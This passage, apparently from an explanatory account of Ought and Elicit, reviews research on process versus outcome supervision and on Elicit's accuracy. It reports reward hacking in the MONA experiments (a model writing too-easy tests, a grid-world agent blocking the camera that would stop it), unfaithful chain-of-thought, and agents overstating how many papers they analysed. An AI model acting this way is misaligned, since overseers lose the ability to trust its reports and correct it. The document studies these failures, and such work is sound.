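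To find the faulty steps, Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source tool that records a program's function calls and displays them as a tree. Even in a run with thousands of calls, a developer can open any one to see the model's input and output and check, for example, whether the program selected the wrong passage or misinterpreted the right one.

The case studies covered placebos in medical trials, the participants in such trials, and questions about papers on language processing. The starting point was the method that Elicit then used, in which one model ranked the paragraphs and another answered from the top one. Accuracy on papers held back for testing changed as follows:

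| Task | Cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments did the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

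The gains are large, though some of the samples are small. Correct descriptions of placebos, for instance, rose from 5 to 13 out of 20. Reppert and colleagues also wrote a few keyword rules based on words like "placebo" and "open-label". On the first task, these rules were right in 45 of 48 cases, against 47 for the full program. The rules described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time, so the decomposition was much more useful on the harder task.

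ICE worked as Ought intended, but its traces also gave evidence against copying human reasoning. The developers had written one branch of the placebo program to follow their own method: list the groups in the trial, see whether any of them looks like a placebo group, and check whether participants could tell which group they were in. Whenever this branch found a placebo group, it also indicated that participants might have been able to tell, so it returned "unclear". Nearly all of the gain came from a simpler branch that asked the same question about every paragraph and combined the answers.

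Reppert and colleagues wrote that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long papers. Their main model could handle only 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) at a time, including its answer. Later models can read a whole paper at once, so the same decompositions would probably help less today.

The developers also always had the correct answers, which they used to find failures and to decide whether each change had helped. The study therefore shows that people can use known outcomes to improve a process they can read. It didn't test the essay's main concern, the case in which nobody knows the answer and supervisors can judge only the steps. It also didn't compare the programs with a model trained end to end on the same questions. Reppert and colleagues expected that, without better tools, outcome-based training would eventually "crush" process supervision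 on performance.

### Whether supervised steps are the real reasoning

At DeepMind, a team led by Uesato had meanwhile compared the two kinds of training directly. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for language models trained on school mathematics. In the simplest outcome-based version, a model learned from its own solutions whenever they reached the right answer. The process-based version learned from worked solutions that people had written. The two models got a similar share of final answers wrong, 23.5% for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the process-trained one. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% from the process-trained model. One solution, for example, found the right number of face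 masks after stating that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

With better methods for choosing among solutions, these rates of faulty reasoning fell to 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final answers and 3.8% for the best process-based one. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The rates were 2.1% and 0.5% when a step counted as faulty only if both raters said so, and 22.8% and 7.1% when one rater was enough.

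Uesato and colleagues also found that a model could learn a good deal about steps from outcomes. They trained a second model to predict from each step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but the actual outcomes only 77% of the time. Using that model to provide rewards cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not carry over to other subjects. In mathematics a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, while in other work bad behaviour can improve the score, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied. Results from mathematics may therefore understate the value of supervising steps. The following year, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that process supervision gave better results than outcome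 supervision even in mathematics.

All of this assumes that the written steps are the ones that produce the answer. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can omit what really influenced it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting up a question helps. Asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, their model could write two subquestions about when each band formed. It then answered each one without seeing the original question, and used the two dates to answer it. They compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought on 1,200 questions from four tests:

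| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone inserted a mistake into the reasoning | 9.6% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 9.2 points |

The second row suggests that the model relied more on its stated reasoning when it answered subquestions separately. The third suggests that separating the subquestions also reduced the influence of the user's hint, which the model never mentioned in its reasoning. There was no clear difference between the methods under a second kind of bias, in which the right answer to every example was "A". The study covered only one model, from 2023, but it is the best direct evidence here that factored cognition can make reasoning checkable. Accuracy fell by about four points, however, and some subquestions made no sense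 without their context, a problem familiar from Ought's work with people.

Google DeepMind researchers, among them Rohin Shah, later tested whether approving steps in advance can prevent outcome gaming. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed what counts towards the training of each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step at time t with the rewards that come after it:

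r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

r(t) + approval(t)

The overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be, without waiting for the outcome. A system trained this way is rewarded for a step that sets up a later trick only if the overseer approves of the step itself.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, which raised its reward without making the code correct. Under MONA, a judge assessed the tests before the model wrote any code, and the model didn't learn to make them too easy. In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was meant to push one box into a hole. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera that would have stopped it, so that it could push in more boxes.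 The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and didn't block the camera.

Byrnes later added MONA to the title of his post as a newer name for the idea he had criticised. The MONA experiments support the part of the idea he had accepted, that this kind of training doesn't reinforce tricks spread over several steps. They don't test for a single step that deceives the overseer. In these small settings, the researchers could supply an overseer who knew what a good step looked like. Finding one is the main difficulty with a policy whose effects will take thirty years to appear.

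## Elicit as an alignment strategy (2020–2026)

Ought ran its last experiments with people at the end of 2019, then began building software. The first version of Elicit was for forecasters, who could use it to build probability distributions, track their beliefs over time and get alerts when a forecast changed. Ought wanted to automate the open-ended reasoning behind their judgments.

While building Ergo, a programming library for forecasting, Ought found that the underlying research held back many forecasts, as it explained in its August 2022 AMA. In 2021 it developed Elicit into an assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Researchers already cared how people reached their conclusions, so they were natural users for a system with visible steps. About 10,000 people a month used Elicit by August 2022, and a year later Elicit put the figure at over 200,000.

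By then Elicit was no longer part of the nonprofit. Ought (2023) announced on 25 September that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for investors but also has a stated public purpose. Ought sold the new company its intellectual property, and most of its staff moved there. An independent board of Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had no conflicts of interest in the new company, decided to sell. They argued that Elicit could now raise money and grow, and that Ought's stake in it also made the sale financially sensible. Elicit had raised $9 million. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit returned profits.

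### Why a product might make AI safer

In 2022 Ought named two conditions for Elicit's success. Elicit should radically increase the amount of good reasoning in the world, both by helping experts go further and by making careful reasoning easier for everyone else. It should also be a working, scalable system made of steps people can understand, so that others could learn from it how to build safe advanced AI. A tool that gave excellent answers by opaque means would meet only the first condition, because it would improve decisions without demonstrating process supervision.

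In the AMA, Ought said it wanted Elicit to be an "existence proof" for its approach, which other developers would then copy because it worked better, whether or not they cared about safety. After the spin-off, Elicit's staff developed this into an argument about "alignment windfalls". An alignment windfall is an investment that should help make powerful AI safe and also makes a company money over the next 3 to 12 months, whereas an alignment tax should help with safety but costs the company money over that period. Companies can only pursue the windfalls they know about, and they tend to keep their discoveries secret. Anyone who finds a windfall and publicises it can therefore change what other companies build. Elicit was the main example, because its users' reputations depend on the claims they make, and they will pay for a system whose claims they can trace.

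The argument works only if customers can tell a sound process from one that just looks sound. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, another of its examples, shows the difficulty. People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly. This counts as a windfall because it made models both better behaved and more valuable. But it also rewards answers that merely seem good, the weakness Stuhlmüller and Byun had warned about in their 2022 essay. Elicit's staff conceded that the method is far from a complete solution. A year's profits are weak evidence that a method will keep a much more capable system safe.

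A commenter on the 2022 plan asked whether Ought should care less about commercial success and focus on designing safe systems. Ought replied that, as a nonprofit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product and would pursue one only as far as this furthered aligned reasoning. The spin-off removed that safeguard the next year. Stuhlmüller and Byun announced another $22 million of funding in February 2025, and by June 2026 Elicit was working with seven of the top 20 life sciences companies, according to their interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Radically Better Reasoning*. In the interview, Stuhlmüller said that a company that just kept improving its user metrics would probably not achieve Elicit's mission, so the founders had to plan carefully for it. This stated intention does not legally or otherwise bind the company.

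Commercial pressure has so far favoured checkable work in medicine. Drug companies have to justify their claims to regulators and to whoever pays for the drug, so they have good reason to buy traceable evidence. But medicine already has well-developed standards of evidence. The questions that first motivated Stuhlmüller, such as whether a policy will look wise in thirty years, have weaker standards and probably fewer paying customers.

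The same commenter worried that Elicit would speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on safety. Ought answered that if Elicit was useful enough to matter for capabilities, it would also be very useful for safety, and that it would draw developers towards a safer kind of system. By this argument, the benefits would grow along with the harm, but not necessarily as fast, because a general research tool helps whoever uses it and many more people work on capabilities than on safety. Ought planned to shift the balance by concentrating on safety researchers, but admitted that it wasn't yet doing this very well. When Elicit became a company, its announcement listed OpenAI among the places where researchers used it. The harm is probably still small because, as Ought pointed out, other organisations work on capabilities directly.

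A harder objection, raised in the AMA, is that the models inside a system like Elicit might themselves be misaligned. Ought replied that it aimed to combine small models, each known to do its own job properly, into larger systems that people could trust because of how they were built. It didn't expect to avoid end-to-end training entirely, but thought that every reduction helped. Elicit has since moved away from that plan. It still does some fine-tuning, mainly for efficiency, but it relies on models from large AI companies, and Stuhlmüller said in the interview that all of these are trained on outcomes. Elicit can therefore supervise the steps between model calls, but not the models' original training.

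### Running the same step on every paper

Elicit's early workflow for literature reviews followed a fixed sequence of searching, summarising, screening, extracting data and writing. In spring 2025 the company began rebuilding the product around agents, language models that choose their own next steps. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that the difficulty was keeping the process systematic without losing the models' flexibility.

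The solution was a small programming language. A research agent uses it to write programs that call reasoning primitives, which are fixed operations such as screening a paper or extracting data from it. For a question about a drug's side effects, the program might screen 10,000 papers against the same criteria and then extract the same details from each one that passed. The agent decides what the program should do, but once the program runs, the agent can't stop reading after thirty papers and summarise the rest from memory. Byun said that paper 9,999 gets the same treatment as paper 5. Each primitive can run on whichever model does that job best, so a large model can plan the work while smaller ones do most of it.

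Stuhlmüller illustrated the need for this with an informal test from a few days before the interview. His team asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had actually analysed. By his account, the typical reply was an apology and an admission that the model had not analysed 100 papers. He didn't say exactly which agents gave this reply, or how many papers they had read. He blamed training that rewards the finished report, since a reader who saw only the report wouldn't have noticed anything wrong.

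The test is an anecdote from someone who sells a remedy, but a program can prevent the fault described. If a program is written to screen 100 papers, the software makes 100 calls and leaves a record of them. Stuhlmüller thought the large AI companies were moving in a similar direction, and mentioned a workflows feature Anthropic had recently launched. That fits the prediction that others would adopt the approach out of self-interest, though he didn't suggest they had copied it from Elicit.

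The program guarantees that each step runs, but not that the model reads the paper correctly or that the agent chose sensible steps. In the 2022 essay's example about iron supplements, people designed the decomposition. Now an outcome-trained model designs it, and people can read the result.

### How accurate the steps are

The most important step in a literature review is finding the studies, because nothing later can make up for a missing one. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, gave Elicit the questions behind four recent health reviews in February and March 2025. For each question, Elicit picked the 500 papers it judged most relevant and screened them against the review's criteria. Lau and Golder then counted how many relevant studies it ended up including:

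| Review | Relevant studies | Elicit included | Original review included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 16 (28%) | 56 (97%) |
| Promoting physical activity | 51 | 13 (25%) | 50 (98%) |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 36 (69%) | 48 (92%) |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 16 (36%) | 41 (91%) |

Elicit's average sensitivity, the share of relevant studies it included, was 39.5%. A search for a systematic review should reach at least 90%. The comparison somewhat favours the original reviews, because the list of relevant studies consists of those they found plus the few that only Elicit found. Even so, Elicit missed most of the known studies in three of the four reviews. Most of the missed studies were lost in the search, before any screening. On average, 81% of the studies that the search missed were in Semantic Scholar, the database that Elicit searches.

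Lau and Golder were more impressed by Elicit's precision. On average, 41.8% of the studies it included were relevant, compared with 7.55% of the results from the original reviews' searches. But Elicit's figure covers only papers that had passed its screening, while the other covers everything the searches returned. Of the 500 papers Elicit first retrieved on vaping, 27 were relevant by Lau and Golder's counts, or about 5%.

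The screening was also inconsistent. Elicit included nine studies of physical activity from before 2015, although the criteria excluded them. One paper appeared twice in the results. Elicit scored one copy 4.1 and rejected it, but scored the other 4.8 and passed it. Running the same step on every paper therefore doesn't ensure the same answer, even for the same paper.

Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested repeatability more thoroughly in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*. They took seven published reviews in the life and environmental sciences and asked Elicit to reproduce details that people had already extracted, such as the species studied or whether the authors had declared conflicts of interest. For each review, they refined their instructions on eight papers, stopping when Elicit got at least seven right or after five rounds. They then tried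 the successful instructions on eight new papers. Elicit supplied free accounts but did not help design the study.

Of 90 sets of instructions, 70 reached the target on the first eight papers, but only 48 of those 70 reached it again on the new ones. Some decline was likely because eight papers are a small test. Instructions that work 80% of the time would get at least seven out of eight right about half the time. Overall accuracy on the new papers was 86.6%. On a subset of details that two people had worked on independently, their answers differed in 1.9% of cases, and Elicit's answers differed from the agreed answer in 10.6%. Elicit's answers also revealed eight mistakes in the human data.

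When colleagues repeated the test from other accounts, with the same papers and instructions, 476 of 536 answers matched. The evidence Elicit gave for its answers was much less stable. The supporting quotations matched in 200 cases and differed in 248, with at least one quotation missing in the rest. (The study's abstract gives 46% as the share that matched, but by the study's own counts 46% differed.) The written reasoning matched in only 158 cases. These differences suggest that the stated reasoning is partly a justification composed afterwards, which is a problem for a product that sells checkable steps. They don't prove error, because different quotations can support the same correct answer.

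In May 2025 Elicit made its "high accuracy" mode the default for everyone. Lagisz and colleagues repeated the test a month later and got 82.1% accuracy, a drop that could be due to chance. About 77% of the answers matched the earlier ones, but none of the written reasoning did. A research team that started a review in April could therefore have got different data if it finished in June.

Elicit leaves out information more often than it gets it wrong. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) compared Elicit with trained reviewers on seven kinds of information from 20 randomised trials. Elicit's answer was wrong or different in 4.3% of cases and left out something important in 45.7%. It did best on study design, but 19 of its 20 answers on the effects of the treatment were incomplete.

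Elicit's own figures are considerably better. In May 2026 it reported 95% recall (another name for sensitivity) in searching, 97% in screening abstracts, 99% in screening full papers and 96% in extracting data, across 994 reviews from Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews in medicine. In August 2026 it reported 60.3% recall within the first 50 results on BioASQ, a test of biomedical search, against 40.3% for the next-best system. Elicit explains that the experts behind BioASQ list papers that are sufficient to answer each question. BioASQ therefore tests how quickly a search finds useful papers, while a systematic review needs nearly all of them.

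Elicit also cites a randomised trial in which it hallucinated 1.0% of the time over 5,100 data points, as rarely as experienced reviewers did. This low rate is good, but it is little evidence about the omissions that Bianchi and colleagues found. Some of the gap between the company's results and the independent ones probably reflects real improvement, because all three independent tests took place at least a year before Elicit launched its Research Agent in August 2026. It is hard to tell how much, because the newer figures come from the company.

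### Checking an answer without replaying every step

Even if each step were reliable, someone would still have to check a process with thousands of steps. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that Ought had learned from ICE, its tool for displaying a program's steps, that going through the steps in order is an inefficient way to find mistakes and doesn't scale. She favoured separate checks on the result, such as whether its claims contradict one another and how much the conclusion changes when an assumption does. This is a considerable change from the 2022 essay, where supervising each step was the main source of trust.

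Stuhlmüller described the aim as providing each answer with a certificate of reasoning, which is evidence that lets others check that sound reasoning supports the answer. A formal proof does this in mathematics, and others can check it without knowing how its author found it. He considered such certificates very underdeveloped in other subjects, probably because they would have been too much work for people to write. An AI could write them easily. For example, a certificate for a medical recommendation might list the evidence behind it and show which findings would have reversed it.

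For some questions, the certificate has to include the process. If a paper refutes a claim, the AI can produce it, but if no such paper exists, the AI can only show that it searched in a way that would have found one. Lau and Golder's results show how demanding this is, since a search that finds 40% of relevant studies would miss the only refuting paper more often than not.

Stuhlmüller thought that tool calls could supply part of the record. These are an agent's requests to run a search, open a file or do something else outside the model. AI companies often hide a model's chain of thought, which may not be accurate anyway, but users can usually see the tool calls. If an agent judges a new paper's conclusions without having opened the methods section, the tool calls show that it skipped something it needed. They are weaker evidence that an agent used a section, because it can open one and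 then ignore it.

Stuhlmüller speculated, from the outside, that the leading AI companies grade their models' final answers in detail, including on whether they read like an expert's reasoning, but do little to evaluate the process itself. He wanted someone inside a company to look at how a model had made a forecast, without seeing the forecast, and judge whether that process was likely to work. He also warned that partial checks are safer for examining a finished model than for training one, because a model in training will exploit whatever the checks miss. Elicit can make do with partial checks because it doesn't train its own large models, but developers who wanted to follow the 2022 essay's advice and train on process would need more than that.

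### Explicit world models

Stuhlmüller's current research addresses another weakness of models, that they are "easy to push around". A model might put the chance that a clinical trial fails at 30%, then raise it as soon as someone mentions the average failure rate, which an expert would already have considered. He took this as a sign that the model's estimate isn't based on a coherent picture.

The problem became practical for Stuhlmüller when a friend had cancer. Stuhlmüller used Elicit to collect research on treatments, and after filtering he still had roughly 5,000 relevant papers, too many for a model to reason about coherently at once. He wants an AI to build an explicit world model from such material, a representation of the subject that people can inspect and that is kept outside the AI model's weights. The AI would update this world model paper by paper and consult it when answering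 questions. The world model should support predictions and questions about what would happen under a different treatment or what would have happened if the patient had chosen differently.

A simple example shows what consistency requires. Suppose a treatment works for 50% of patients with a certain gene and 10% of those without it, and half of all patients have the gene. The overall success rate must then be

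0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

A chatbot could answer the same question with 30% in one conversation and 45% in another, while a system that had to calculate every answer from the same stored figures would give the same answer each time. A wrong stored figure would make its answers consistently wrong, so the benefit is that people could find the figure and correct it.

This brings Stuhlmüller back to the subject of his doctorate, since probabilistic programs are also explicit models that can answer many questions from one description. But he doesn't want to impose a single format. A diagram of causes suits the biology of a disease, while a company's plans may need a spreadsheet of revenue and a map of which features depend on which. He described keeping these representations in agreement when one of them changes as ongoing research, and said that Elicit had definitely not solved it.

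Future models may do more of their thinking in internal numbers that nobody can read, which would compete with this approach. Stuhlmüller hoped that kind of thinking would fail, and saw a technical reason why it might. Words are discrete, so a listener can round a slightly mispronounced word to the right one, and small errors don't build up over a long chain of reasoning. He expected continuous representations, such as those internal numbers, to do well in some areas, perhaps including the movement of proteins, and didn't claim to know whether they or words would work better overall.

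He was just as uncertain about whether AI will improve society's reasoning. Models already give him better answers to many questions, he said, but how governments and large AI projects make decisions as the technology spreads matters most, and most of those decisions are still to come. Training that rewards persuasive answers could make public reasoning worse, while training for truth could improve it, and people who reason better might then put more effort into improving their tools. He also warned that users may not notice which is happening to them. He recalled a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.
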